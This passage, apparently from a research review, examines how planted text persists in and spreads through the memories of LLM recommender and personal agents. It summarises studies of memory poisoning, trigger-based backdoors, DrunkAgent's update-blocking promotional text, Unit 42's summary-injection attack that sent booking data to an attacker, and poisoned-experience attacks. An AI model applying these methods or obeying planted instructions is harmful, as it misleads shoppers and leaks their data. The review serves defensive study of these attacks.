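The models distinguished between sources to some extent, keeping an average of 61.5% of the claims that came from the user and 26.0% of those that came from elsewhere. But about two thirds of the outside claims they kept (17.8 of the 26.0 points) ended up with too much authority. The share of all outside claims kept with too much authority ranged from 5.2% for GPT-5.5 to 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's rate was low largely because it stored so little, and it also lost nearly half of what users had said.

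Leaving claims out therefore hides how badly the models handle the ones they keep. Zhan and colleagues showed this by marking the claim and requiring the model to store it, which raised the share of outside claims given too much authority from 21.6% under plain instructions to 55.8%. When they also told the model to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement, the share fell to 9.9%, and the models still kept 82.5% of the outside claims.

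A recommender's instructions may have an effect like that marking, because a model told to record tastes will probably keep a sentence about trusting an audio brand. Judging by its worked example of the CD buyer, AgentCF's written descriptions list tastes without recording their sources. An outside claim that gets into such a description would therefore lose its source.

### What agents do once the source is gone

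In a second experiment, Zhan and colleagues gave the seven models a stored claim and a task that required a detail found only in that claim. The models were forbidden to act on the claim unless it came from the user, in which case acting on it was correct. The table shows the averages.

| What the agent received | Forbidden action taken (%) | Correct action taken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3 | 49.4 |
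| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Claim without its source, plus a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Claim without its source, plus the correct authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Claim with its source described in words, plus the correct label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

When notes left out the source, agents acted on other people's claims as often as on the user's own. Describing the source in the note helped only a little, so even "Brand N's guide claims..." would be weak protection. The general warning made agents ignore good and bad memories alike. That would harm a recommender, much like the loss of personalization that Xiang and colleagues saw when they told a model to be selective about memory.

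Separate labels worked much better, even when a model assigned them automatically. Zhan and colleagues ran the whole process, from conversation to stored memory to action, on all 350 pairs. Without labels, the agent took 59 forbidden actions, all based on outside claims that had survived the writing step. There were 139 such claims, so the agent acted on 42.4% of them. With automatic labels, it took no forbidden actions, and the number of correct actions went from 139 to 140.

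That run used one model to write and act and another to assign the labels, so other pairings may do worse. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when it had correct labels but no description of the source. Labels may also be less effective in a recommender. In these tests, they work by blocking a specific action, such as entering a particular value in a user's account. A ranking has no single action to block, so an agent that reads an unendorsed claim about brand N may still rank that brand's earbuds a place or two higher.

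### Plain claims

None of these experiments used real advertising. The closest material is plain false information, without commands or specially tuned wording, which agents store at rates from 8% to 100%.

In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) put such claims into ordinary conversations with a personal, a medical and a financial agent. A-MEM, LangMem and Mem0 stored them in 87% to 100% of attempts. Mem0's rate was at least 97%, well above its rate in *MemoryDojo*, probably because the claims were in the conversation itself rather than at the end of a tool's output. The plain claims did not affect the answers to later test questions, because the search never ranked them first. This offers shoppers little reassurance, since a claim about headphones shares its subject with every request for headphones, so the search may rank it higher.

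Whether an agent stores planted content can depend more on its memory policy than on the text. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that ran on the same language model. They disguised false information as ordinary knowledge and placed it in documents, emails and other material that the agents read during a task. OpenClaw, which writes to memory sparingly, stored it in 8.33% of cases, compared with 64.50% for Hermes, which writes far more freely.

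In a later session, the stored claims affected a related request in 5.93% of cases with OpenClaw and 42.12% with Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each agent gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. Hermes loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model starts a search.

Repetition makes a claim more likely to survive summarizing. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw and Hermes condense it into memory. Dash and colleagues note that the instructions for this step typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and the model tends to treat repeated statements as important. Repeated claims entered memory in 45.10% of cases with OpenClaw and 85.17% with Hermes. The researchers repeated the claims deliberately, but in ordinary shopping an agent may also find the same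 brand slogan in a listing, a buying guide and several reviews.

The format of the stored text also matters. A different paper titled *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of store on 1,227 test cases, more than half of which involved a false preference. Planted text changed the agents' answers most often when the store kept whole passages, somewhat less often when it kept summarized notes, and least often when it split everything into separate facts. Across all three stores and ten models, planted text changed 62.55% of answers.

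The store with summarized notes also kept the original passages, so the agent could still retrieve planted text in its original form. A system that discards the originals might filter out more planted text, but it might also help an attacker who splits a claim across several harmless-looking entries. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, such attacks often failed because the search did not return all the pieces together. A summary that merged the pieces would remove that obstacle.

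### Text designed to survive

Planted text designed for one kind of memory can fail in another. An older method called AgentPoison joins a harmful claim to a trigger, a phrase that makes the system retrieve the claim when a later request contains that phrase. In Wang, Chen and Yang's tests, a store that saved text unchanged kept both parts every time. Mem0, which uses a model to extract memories, kept both in 57% of attempts with the personal agent, 7% with the medical agent and 1% with the financial agent. The model dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or stored it separately from the claim. A plain advertising claim doesn't depend on a trigger, so extraction may do nothing to stop it.

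*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind *MemoryDojo*) also found that condensing removed much of the planted text, which was a long list of commands. Agents that stored their raw history carried out the attack in about 77% of later rounds. The rate fell to about 12% when agents stored written reflections, and to between 3% and 15% when they stored condensed lessons from experience. The researchers conclude that condensing is not a valid defence, since a command that survives may become a permanent rule. That is fair for an agent that can run commands on a computer, but for a seller the same figures would mean losing at least four fifths of the effect.

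Wang, Chen and Yang designed an attack for systems that extract and rewrite. It binds the trigger and the harmful claim into one natural-sounding statement. They planted the statement once, then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system maintained its memory by consolidation, updating or forgetting. Consolidation here means condensing entries already in memory, whereas Zhan and colleagues use the word for the first writing step. Updating revises entries in light of new information, and forgetting discards entries that seem unimportant.

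In each cell below, the first number is the attack's success rate on requests containing the trigger, and the second is the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions.

| Rounds after planting | Consolidation | Updating | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.86 |

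Summarizing damaged the genuine memories more than the planted one. Between round 10 and round 40, the attack's success fell four points and ordinary accuracy fell twelve. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to summaries that merged related details or added things nobody had said. An operator who summarized the memory more often to remove planted text could therefore lose real preferences first.

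When a separate model paraphrased both the new memories and the later requests, the attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases, while AgentPoison never did.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary promotional text. The success rate covers only requests that contain the trigger, so a shopper would be unaffected if she never used the phrase and her agent never read it on a page. The maintenance experiment also tested only specially designed text. Wang and colleagues think updates left it unchanged because it resembled none of the other entries. A plain line about brand N would resemble the shopper's other notes on audio, so an update would be more likely to compare it with her own statements and replace it.

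### Getting back in after removal

Planted text can also survive in a memory system that drops old text, if the agent keeps rereading the source. In *Zombie Agents*, one type of agent kept only its most recent text. Ordinary injected commands disappeared once enough new text had come in. The researchers' attack told the agent to revisit the attacker's web page before every action, which kept adding fresh copies of the command. The command was still in the agent's context after more than 20 rounds.

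A seller might get the same result without any such command. The product listing stays online, and a shopping agent may read it again whenever it considers the earbuds. Each reading is another chance for the claim to be stored in memory, even if most summaries leave it out.

The second type of agent in *Zombie Agents* searched a database of 3,000 entries. After 300 rounds of tasks that led the agent to the attacker's page, the database held about 240 copies of the planted text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injected commands. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated request, about 23 were planted. Ranking entries by relevance did not keep the planted text out of the results. However, few shoppers would visit one seller's page 300 times.

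### A session summary that carried instructions forward

In October 2025, Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* demonstrated that attackers can plant content through the summarizing step itself. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents. This commercial platform summarizes each session when it ends and adds the summary to the agent's system instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days.

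A user asked an assistant to read a web page containing invisible instructions. The assistant answered normally because the instructions targeted the model that would later summarize the conversation. That model recorded the user's goals and the assistant's actions, then added the attacker's instructions under an invented heading, "validation goal". When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker's server.

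This is an extreme case of authority collapse, since text from a stranger's web page ended up among the agent's own instructions. It is weaker evidence on whether a short summary filters out stray claims, because the platform's default template included an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation. Unit 42 also reported a single working demonstration, gave no success rate, and left the platform's optional safety filter, Guardrails, off.

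Amazon responded that Guardrails, with its policy against prompt attacks, protects effectively against this. It may well do so for hidden commands, but text that merely praises a brand is harder to catch. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors of injected instructions. The one with the best overall balance caught 84.44% of attacks with visible warning signs, such as explicit commands, but 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary information.

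### The model that writes the memory

A model that selects what to store can also leave content out. Wang and colleagues tried their attack on Hermes by presenting a harmful medical recommendation as the user's personal preference. The agent stored it every time with four of the seven models they tested, in 83% of attempts with GPT-5.4, and in 20% with Claude Opus 4.6.

In an earlier test, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases when a separate memory system wrote the memories and Claude only used them to answer questions. In Hermes, where Claude did both, it succeeded in 12%. Wang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps a model more when it decides what to remember than when it uses existing memories. A model would have much less reason to refuse to store a false preference for a headphone brand, because remembering which brands a shopper likes is part of a recommender's job.

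## Does reflection weaken planted content or build on it?

Reflection is the step in which an agent draws a conclusion about the shopper from her actions and writes that conclusion into memory. It can strengthen or weaken a planted claim. The agent has reason to drop the line about trusting brand N if she buys a rival brand, and to keep the line and add to it if she buys brand N.

In a test on AgentCF, reflection mostly preserved planted content and seldom built on it. About four fifths of the users who had picked up a planted phrase still carried one in each later round, and the agent added new reasoning to the phrase in only 3% to 17% of cases. But the phrases were vague praise that hardly any purchase could contradict, so the results may differ for a claim about a particular brand.

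### One round of collaborative reflection

AgentCF learns from a record of real purchases, one purchase at a time. The system shows a language model, playing the shopper, one item she bought ($i^+$) and one she didn't ($i^-$). Zhang and colleagues made the choice hard on purpose. They favoured popular products when picking the unbought item and listed it first, because language models lean towards items that are popular or near the top. The model picks an item, $i^o$, and explains why:

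$$i^o = f_{\text{LLM}}(M_u;\ M_{i^-};\ M_{i^+})$$

The system compares the pick with the record and then updates three texts:

$$M_u^{s\prime} \leftarrow \text{Reflection}^u(i^o;\ y;\ M_u;\ M_{i^-};\ M_{i^+})$$

$$M_{i^+}' \leftarrow \text{Reflection}^i(i^o;\ y;\ M_u;\ M_{i^-};\ M_{i^+})$$

$$M_u^{l\prime} \leftarrow \text{Append}(M_u^l;\ M_u^s)$$

Here $y$ is the model's explanation, $M_u^s$ is the shopper's current description, and $M_u^l$ is the pool of her earlier descriptions. The first two lines rewrite the shopper's description and the bought item's memory. The third adds her old description to the pool.

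After a wrong pick, the model is instructed to find the mistake in its explanation, infer new likes and dislikes from the two items, and delete anything in the old description that conflicts with them. The new description has at most 180 words and puts the new preferences first. The item's text has at most 50 words and should keep what was valuable from earlier buyers. Choice and reflection repeat until the model picks the item the shopper bought, for at most two rounds. After a correct pick, the system skips the search for mistakes but still updates the memories.

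Suppose the shopper's description reads "I want light earbuds for running. I trust brand N for audio." The table shows what one round might do to the planted second sentence. The outcomes are invented, but they follow AgentCF's instructions.

| What she really bought | What the model picks | Effect on the planted claim | Item memory that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand P's earbuds, paired with brand N's | Brand N's, "because I trust brand N" | The model deletes it, or narrows it to "I trust brand N for listening at home" | Brand P's: "suits runners who want a secure fit" |
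| Brand N's earbuds, paired with brand P's | Brand N's, for the same reason | The model keeps it and may add a reason: "I trust brand N for sound and fit" | Brand N's: "suits runners who want a brand they trust" |
| A tent, paired with another tent | Either tent | The model keeps it, because nothing conflicts with it | The tent's |

Even the first row is only a partial correction, because the old description goes into the pool with the planted line still in it, and AgentRAG could retrieve it.

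The system also does not update the memory of the unbought item. Zhang and colleagues found that models' comments on such items were too negative and ignored their appeal to other users. When the shopper turns down brand N's earbuds, the system may therefore revise its memory of her, but it adds nothing negative to its memory of the earbuds.

### Following a planted phrase through five rounds

Hao and colleagues tested persistence by running AgentCF on purchases of CDs and vinyl records by 100 ordinary users. They added one artificial user, the probe, whose starting description contained four rare phrases, including "emotionally charged" and "unforgettable performances". They removed the probe after round 1 and ran four more rounds with the ordinary users. They also did a parallel set of runs without the probe.

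The researchers counted an ordinary user as having admitted the planted content once the user's current description contained at least one of the four phrases. They then checked the user's description in each later round. Lag 1 is the first round after admission, lag 2 the second, and so on. The researchers repeated the test with more common phrases. The table gives averages over 10 runs.

| | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 |
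|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users followed | 30 | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Still carrying a rare phrase | 78.0% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 81.6% |
| Agent had added new reasoning | 3.3% | 3.4% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Still carrying a phrase, in the test with common phrases | 72.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 76.4% |

Without the probe user, the rare phrases appeared 2% of the time and the common ones 15%. Hao and colleagues conclude that reflection keeps admitted content active long after its source is gone. They also argue that an agent that adds reasoning to a phrase has accepted it as a premise, which makes the phrase harder to dilute.

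The 2% baseline may make the effect look larger than it is. It measures how often the phrases turn up among all users, whereas the 78% to 82% measures how often they stay with users who already have them. A fairer baseline would be how often a phrase that arose naturally in a user's description is still there a round later. If that figure were also about 80%, AgentCF would be keeping most of what it writes, planted or not. This seems quite likely, since AgentCF instructs the model to carry over old preferences that don't conflict with new ones.

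The figure for lag 4 is nearly useless because only users who admitted a phrase in round 1 could be followed for four more rounds, and each run had about two of them. The rate without the probe user is also two in 100, so these users might have had the phrase anyway. One of the four phrases, "complete after midnight session", was the title of an album in the catalogue, so a user could have picked it up just by buying the album.

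The evidence that reflection builds on planted content is thin as well. At lags 1 and 2, added reasoning appears for about one user per run. At lag 3 it appears for about three, and at lag 4 there are too few users to tell whether the rise continued. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which reasoning was new. The researchers didn't report whether phrases with added reasoning lasted longer than other phrases, as their argument about dilution would predict.

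### Kept, or picked up again?

The ordinary users never interacted with the probe user, but the phrases could reach them through the memories of items that the probe user had interacted with. Those items stayed in the system after the probe user had gone, so a user might lose a phrase and then pick it up again from an item. The measure also counts any of the four phrases, so a user who lost one and gained another would look the same as one who had kept the same phrase throughout.

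The share of users still carrying a phrase stayed near 80% at lags 2 and 3. If every user had a 78% chance of keeping the phrase from one round to the next, and nobody regained it, the share would have fallen to about 61% at lag 2 and 47% at lag 3.

The table also shows how quickly users picked up phrases for the first time. About 2 users had admitted one by the end of round 1 and 18 by the end of round 2, so roughly 16% of the remaining users took one up in a single round. If users who had lost a phrase regained one at the same rate, the share at lag 2 would be

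$$0.78 \times 0.78 + 0.22 \times 0.16 \approx 0.64$$

This is well short of the observed 81.7%. Reaching that figure would require about 95% of the users who had lost a phrase to regain one in the next round. The figures for lags 1 and 2 cover nearly the same users, so a change in the group can't explain much of the gap.

More probably, some users lost the phrase at once and others kept it throughout. But a user may keep it only because the system goes on showing her items whose memories contain it. The phrase would then persist in the item memories, and the system would keep copying it into her description, so correcting her description would have little lasting effect. Cleaning the item memories after round 1 would show whether users' descriptions keep the phrase without this repeated copying.

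### Keeping the item memory from changing

A seller who edits a product description has the opposite problem from the probe user. AgentCF rewrites the item's text after each purchase, so the promotional wording has to survive every rewrite. In *Get the Agents Drunk*, Yang and colleagues present DrunkAgent, an attack that tries to block these updates. If the attack works, the promotional wording lasts because the agent's reflection never rewrites it.

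The attacker can't see inside the shop's recommender, so DrunkAgent tunes its text on a stand-in built with the open model Llama 3. One component writes readable promotional text and another works on blocking the update. The stand-in ranks the product against popular items, with the product listed last, for a shopper with a bland profile such as "I enjoy listening to CDs very much". Text that does well in this test should appeal to many kinds of shopper.

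Yang and colleagues report that DrunkAgent outperformed earlier attacks on several recommender agents. When Hao and colleagues compared it with their own attack, its results were much less consistent. They measured the exposure rate E@20, the share of ordinary users who see the promoted item among their top 20 recommendations.

| Products | AgentCF | AgentSEQ | AgentRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 1.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |
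| Films and TV | 11.0% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Car products | 4.0% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Musical instruments | 58.6% | 56.6% | 55.6% |

Each user's list ranked 100 candidates, so a random order would put an item in the top 20 for 20% of users. DrunkAgent exceeded that rate for musical instruments on all three systems, but otherwise only for CDs on AgentRAG. The promoted items were little-known products that would probably have ranked below average without an attack. Hao and colleagues don't report how often those items reached the top 20 without one, so a result like 11% could be a real gain or no gain.

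Another test used versions of the three systems that never update item memories, so the seller's text stays as written without any trick. Without updates, DrunkAgent's exposure rate on AgentRAG rose from 15% to 24% for films but fell from 38% to 4% for CDs. Text that persists in an item's memory evidently doesn't always move the item up the list. However, the test didn't measure whether DrunkAgent had stopped the item memories from updating in the first place, so it can't show which part of the attack failed.

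### From a correct experience to a wrong rule

Reflection can turn even correct planted content into bad advice. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, gave general-purpose agents solved problems in maths, medicine and the use of software tools. Each solution was correct for an unusual case, but its method failed on most ordinary ones. The researchers added a warning that something terrible would happen if the agent solved the case any other way. When the agents reflected on these cases, they tended to write a general rule to use the method on similar tasks.

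In the notation of the paper, the attacker looks for a method $m_e$ that solves the chosen case but has a very low success rate across normal tasks $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_t[S(t, m_e)] < \epsilon$$

$S$ is 1 if the method solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and $\epsilon$ is a small number. A filter that checks whether each stored case is correct would let the planted content through, because the error appears only when the agent generalizes.

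The table compares three versions of each agent by the percentage of tasks they solved.

| Model and task | No memory | Reflection, no attack | Reflection, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, maths | 82.57 | 91.43 | 40.29 |
| GPT-4o, medicine | 84.29 | 87.14 | 42.86 |
| GPT-4o, tools | 93.86 | 98.25 | 86.84 |
| GPT-5.4, maths | 96.00 | 98.86 | 28.57 |
| GPT-5.4, medicine | 91.71 | 93.14 | 69.43 |
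| GPT-5.4, tools | 98.25 | 100.00 | 96.49 |

Reflection helped every agent a little when no cases were poisoned, but with poisoned cases, every agent did worse than it would have with no memory. In the tool tasks, much of the harm was wasted effort. GPT-5.4 still solved nearly all of them, but its average number of steps rose from 1.31 to 3.08.

A recommender could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a runner with very small ears finds that only brand N's earbuds stay in. That is worth remembering, but an agent might wrongly conclude that brand N is best for sport. Checking the stored experience against the facts would not reveal the mistake, because the experience itself is true.

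Two differences make the attack less of a threat to shoppers. The memory in *OEP* only adds rules:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup R(\hat{H}_t)$$

Here $R(\hat{H}_t)$ stands for the rules that reflection extracts from the filtered history of past cases. This update has no step for removing a rule that later turns out to be wrong, whereas AgentCF compares the shopper's description with a real purchase in every round. The attack also relies on the warning of severe harm. Wang and colleagues argue that without it, correct but unusual cases would rarely lead an agent to the exact rule the attacker wants. A headphone seller would probably struggle to make such a warning believable, but a seller of child car seats or allergy-safe food would find it easier.

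### When an accepted suggestion counts as taste

AgentCF's experiments used purchases that people had made without its help, so the record was independent evidence of what they liked. In a working shop, purchases are less independent because the system's recommendations influence them. The planted line moves brand N's earbuds to the top of the list, the shopper buys them partly because they came first, and the system stores the purchase as evidence that she likes brand N. The next recommendation is then based on a real purchase as well as the false line.

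Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested a loop of this kind on a simulated social network. The agent there wasn't the recommender. It managed a person's account, reading a feed of posts and liking some of them, while a conventional recommender chose the feed. The recommender represented posts and user profiles as vectors and scored each post $p$ for user $u$ as

$$s(u,p) = \text{sim}(u,p)\left[1 + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{q \in L}\text{sim}(p,q)\right]$$

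where sim is the similarity of two vectors and $L$ is the set of recently liked posts, normally the last five. A post therefore scores well if it resembles both the profile and the recent likes.

Likes can outweigh the profile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary post has a similarity of 0.80 to the profile and a planted post has 0.70. Before any likes, the ordinary post ranks higher. Now suppose the agent has liked several earlier posts from the same attacker, so the planted post has a similarity of 0.95 to the recent likes and the ordinary post has 0.60. The planted post scores $0.70 \times 1.95 \approx 1.37$ and the ordinary one scores $0.80 \times 1.60 = 1.28$, so the planted post now ranks higher.

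Xing and colleagues added 200 planted posts to a pool of 2,000 ordinary ones and made no further changes to the pool. The planted posts were divided into five stages, with the first closely matching the user's profile and each later stage matching it slightly less. Across six models acting for the user, posts from the last stage first filled half of the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds out of 400. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed even though their similarity to the profile alone would not have qualified them. The agents liked 32 to 57 of these.

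A moderate number of likes on the planted posts was enough to change which posts came next. GPT-5.4-nano liked between 9.0% and 13.7% of the planted posts, depending on their style, compared with 12.3% of the ordinary ones.

The loop has a limit, which Xing and colleagues derive under simplifying assumptions. Let $\sigma_\star$ be the profile similarity of an ordinary post that only just qualifies for the feed, and $\sigma$ that of a planted post in the last stage. Once the recent likes all come from that stage, their similarity to the next planted post is close to 1, so its score is about $2\sigma$. The ordinary post scores about $\sigma_\star(1 + \sigma\sigma_\star)$. The planted post keeps its place if

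$$2\sigma \geq \sigma_\star(1 + \sigma\sigma_\star), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \sigma \geq \frac{\sigma_\star}{2 - \sigma_\star^2}$$

With $\sigma_\star = 0.80$, the lowest workable value of $\sigma$ is about 0.59. Likes can therefore move a feed away from the person's real interests, but only by a limited amount. In a shop with a similar formula, a preference for brand N's running earbuds might grow into a preference for its home speakers, but probably not for tents.

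In the main experiment, the agent had no memory of its own, and the platform's list of likes sustained the loop. Xing and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-nano a memory of its last 1, 2, 5 or 10 likes, with three settings. In the neutral setting, they listed the likes without comment. In the similarity-seeking setting, they told the agent that it tended to like posts resembling those in its memory, and in the novelty-seeking setting, they told it that it tended to avoid such posts.

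These instructions mattered more than the number of likes in memory. Planted posts entered the similarity-seeking agent's feed sooner than the novelty-seeking agent's. With the novelty-seeking agent, far fewer of the posts that depended on past likes got in or received a like. Most recommenders are closer to the similarity-seeking agent because they are meant to find more of what a person already enjoys. Asking for variety would slow the loop, but it would also make the agent pass over things the user wants.

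When the platform's score used a longer list of likes (the last 10 or 20), later stages took somewhat longer to arrive, because older likes kept pulling the feed back towards earlier stages.

In another test, the researchers ran the agent in OpenClaw and restarted its session every round, so it kept no memory of earlier rounds. Planted posts still took up a large share of the feed. Clearing an agent's memory therefore won't stop a loop like this if another system has stored the agent's choices.

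The simulation favoured the attacker in several ways. The attacker knew the user's profile, and there were no other active users whose likes might have made ordinary posts popular. The score also did not account for dislikes. Even if the agent ignored a post a hundred times, the post's score did not fall as a result, so the system had no direct way to learn that a suggestion was unwelcome.

### Can refusals and real purchases correct a false preference?

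AgentCF can record dislikes, which is the best argument that reflection can remove a planted preference. If the shopper keeps choosing other brands, the model is told each time that its pick was wrong and that it should remove whatever conflicts with her real choice. Zhang and colleagues report that, after reflection, about 95% of the simulated users picked the item the real person had bought.

That figure is weaker evidence of correction than it appears, because the model faced the same pair of items whose answer it had just learned. It is more telling that, as the rounds went on, more users picked correctly on their first attempt at a new pair. Mistakes also seem to be useful. When the researchers skipped the model's own choice and only asked it to explain each real purchase, the correct CD came first among ten candidates in 12.0% of tests, compared with 20.7% for the full method. None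 of these tests began with a false preference, so they show that purchases can improve a description, but not how quickly purchases would remove a false preference from it.

The most direct evidence comes from a longer experiment by Hao and colleagues. They had fake accounts promote an item on AgentCF at the start, then let the system run for a total of 20 rounds without further interference. The item's exposure rate fell as ordinary purchases accumulated, but the promotion still had a measurable effect at the end. This is compatible with the five-round probe, because a phrase can stay in most descriptions while newer preferences around it reduce its influence on the ranking.

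For a single shopper, correction depends on how often she refuses the promoted brand. Let $a$ be the chance that she accepts brand N when she shops for audio equipment, and $c$ the chance that a refusal leads the agent to delete the planted line. The line then survives each such purchase with probability

$$1 - (1 - a)c$$

These numbers are again invented. If $a$ and $c$ are both 50%, the line has a 75% chance of surviving each purchase and a 24% chance of surviving five. But the line itself puts brand N at the top of the list, which may make her more likely to accept that brand. If $a$ rises to 80%, the chance of survival rises to 90% per purchase and 59% over five. The planted line would then last longer because it reduces the number of refusals that could expose it.

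People who shop for audio equipment only once every few years would give the agent few chances to learn in any case. A shop could get better evidence by ignoring the user memory for a small share of requests. The planted line would not influence those recommendation lists, so a purchase from them would be a fairer test of whether the shopper prefers brand N.

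## Can planted content reach other users through the memories kept about items?

Planted content can pass from one shopper to another if the recommender rewrites its item memories after each purchase. In a test with 100 simulated users, about 15 ended up with a claim that researchers had planted in the memory of one extra user. Nearly three quarters of them had no item in common with that user. This would be harder for a real seller, because sellers can't write to a shopper's memory directly.

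### From one shopper to the next

In this invented example, Ana's user memory contains the planted line "I trust brand N for audio", and the claim reaches two other shoppers in five steps.

1. Ana buys brand N's earbuds. The system reads her description while it updates the earbuds' memory, and adds that they suit runners who want an audio brand they can trust.
2. Ben looks for earbuds. The system reads the earbuds' memory as it ranks the candidates, and puts them higher on his list.
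3. Ben buys them. The system reads his description together with the earbuds' memory, and rewrites his description to say that he trusts brand N for audio.
4. Ben buys a phone armband. The system adds to the armband's memory that it suits runners who use brand N's earbuds.
5. Cleo buys the same armband, and her description gains a mention of brand N.

At step 2, the claim affects only the earbuds' ranking, so cleaning the earbuds' memory would end the effect. After step 3, Ben's own description contains the claim, so the claim can influence what he sees when he shops for speakers.

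AgentCF is designed to pass preferences between users through item memories, because people who buy the same things often share other tastes. Zhang and colleagues gave one user an unusual preference and found that more and more users with similar purchases came to express it, though the share fell as the circle of users widened. Updating item memories also makes recommendations slightly better. With updates, the correct item ranked first among ten candidates in 20.7% of tests for both CDs and office products, compared with 17.7% for CDs and 18.0% for office products without them. A shop that froze its item memories would close this route but lose about three percentage points on this measure.

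A shopper can also pick up a claim from a product she didn't buy, because AgentCF's reflection step compares that product with the one she bought and reads both products' memories. The system favours popular products as the unbought option, so a claim in a popular product's memory could enter the reflections of many people who never buy it.

Some recommenders lack this route because they update only user memories. Hao and colleagues write the two designs as

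$$(M_u',\ M_i') = \Phi(M_u,\ M_i,\ F) \qquad\text{and}\qquad M_u' = \Phi^u(M_u,\ M_i,\ F)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reflection step and $F$ is the feedback from comparing the model's choice with the real purchase. The design on the left produces a new user memory and a new item memory. The design on the right reads the item's text but never changes it. Under that design, Ana's purchase would leave no trace on the earbuds, and Ben would have nothing to pick up.

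### Hop distance and popular items

Researchers measure how far a claim has to travel using a network that links each user to every item they have bought. A hop-1 user shares at least one item with the person whose memory first held the claim. A hop-2 user shares no items with that person but shares at least one with a hop-1 user. Ben is one hop from Ana, and Cleo is two.

To make one hop, a claim must survive two rewrites, one of an item memory and one of a user memory. If each rewrite kept the claim half the time, it would have a 25% chance of surviving one hop and about a 6% chance of surviving two. Several chains of purchases may connect the same two people, which raises the chance that the claim gets through, but the purchases also have to happen in the right order. If Ben had bought the earbuds before Ana did, her planted line could not have reached him through them.

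An item with $d$ buyers links $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of users, so 2 buyers form one pair and 20 form 190. Hao and colleagues found that hop-1 users connected through popular items made up a disproportionate share of those who took up a planted claim, though they give no figures.

On the other hand, a popular item has more ordinary buyers, whose purchases can push the claim out of its memory. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, modelled this trade-off on the spread of infections. They estimate the odds that an item's memory is contaminated as

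$$R_I = \frac{1-(1-a)^n}{(1-a)\,n\,\gamma + r}$$

Here $a$ is the share of users the attacker controls, $n$ is the number of users who interact with the item in each round, $\gamma$ is how much one ordinary interaction repairs the memory, and $r$ covers any other recovery. The numerator is the chance that the attacker controls at least one of the $n$ users, which can't exceed 1, while the denominator keeps growing with $n$.

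With $a = 5\%$ and the invented values $\gamma = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, the odds are about 0.05 for an item with one user per round, 0.22 with 20 users, and 0.05 again with 200. Moderately popular items would therefore be the most contaminated. Hu and colleagues found that the formula predicted some outcomes much better than others, and they call it an over-simplification, but it shows why popularity may stop helping the attacker beyond some point.

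Experiments with AgentCF used 100 users and catalogues of 200, 100 or 50 films. Planted misinformation contaminated item memories faster and to a greater extent in smaller catalogues, because each film had more users. User memories showed no consistent pattern.

### How far one planted claim travelled

Hao and colleagues measured spread using the probe user from their persistence test, whose starting description contained four planted phrases. They again compared the ordinary users with those in a run without the probe user.

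In a matched control, the probe user interacted with the same items at the same times but had no planted claim in its memory. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the claim from the effect of adding one more customer. The table gives averages over ten paired runs.

| Distance from the probe user | Users | Recommendation drift | Drift in the control | Users who adopted the claim | Adopted in the control |
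|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hop 1 | 12 | 0.397 | 0.003 | 33.6% | 0% |
| Hop 2 | 25 | 0.245 | 0.002 | 25.8% | 0% |
| Further away | 63 | 0.123 | 0.003 | 6.7% | 0% |

Recommendation drift is the average number of places by which items moved in a user's list of top recommendations. If one unit of drift is one place, as this definition suggests, the average item on a hop-1 user's list moved by less than half a place. Drift counts moves up and down alike, so it shows that the planted claim disturbed people's recommendations, but not that it promoted anything.

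The control user's purchases also caused the system to rewrite item memories, yet other people's lists hardly changed, so the drift came from what the claim said. Beyond two hops, drift was still 31% of its hop-1 level, while adoption was down to 20% of its hop-1 level. This difference would be expected if some users' lists changed because the items' memories had changed, even though the users' own descriptions had not.

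Across all 100 users, the average adoption rate was

$$\frac{12 \times 33.6 + 25 \times 25.8 + 63 \times 6.7}{100} \approx 14.7\%$$

That comes to about four users at hop 1, between six and seven at hop 2, and about four further away. Direct neighbours were affected at the highest rate, but most of the affected users were at hop 2 or beyond, because many more users were at those distances.

Spread seems much wider in the persistence test, but that test used a different measure. It followed about 30 users after they had picked up a phrase, and by the fifth round 38% of users had picked one up at some point. It counted anyone whose description contained one of the exact phrases, whereas users counted as adopters only if the language in their final memory matched the meaning of the claim.

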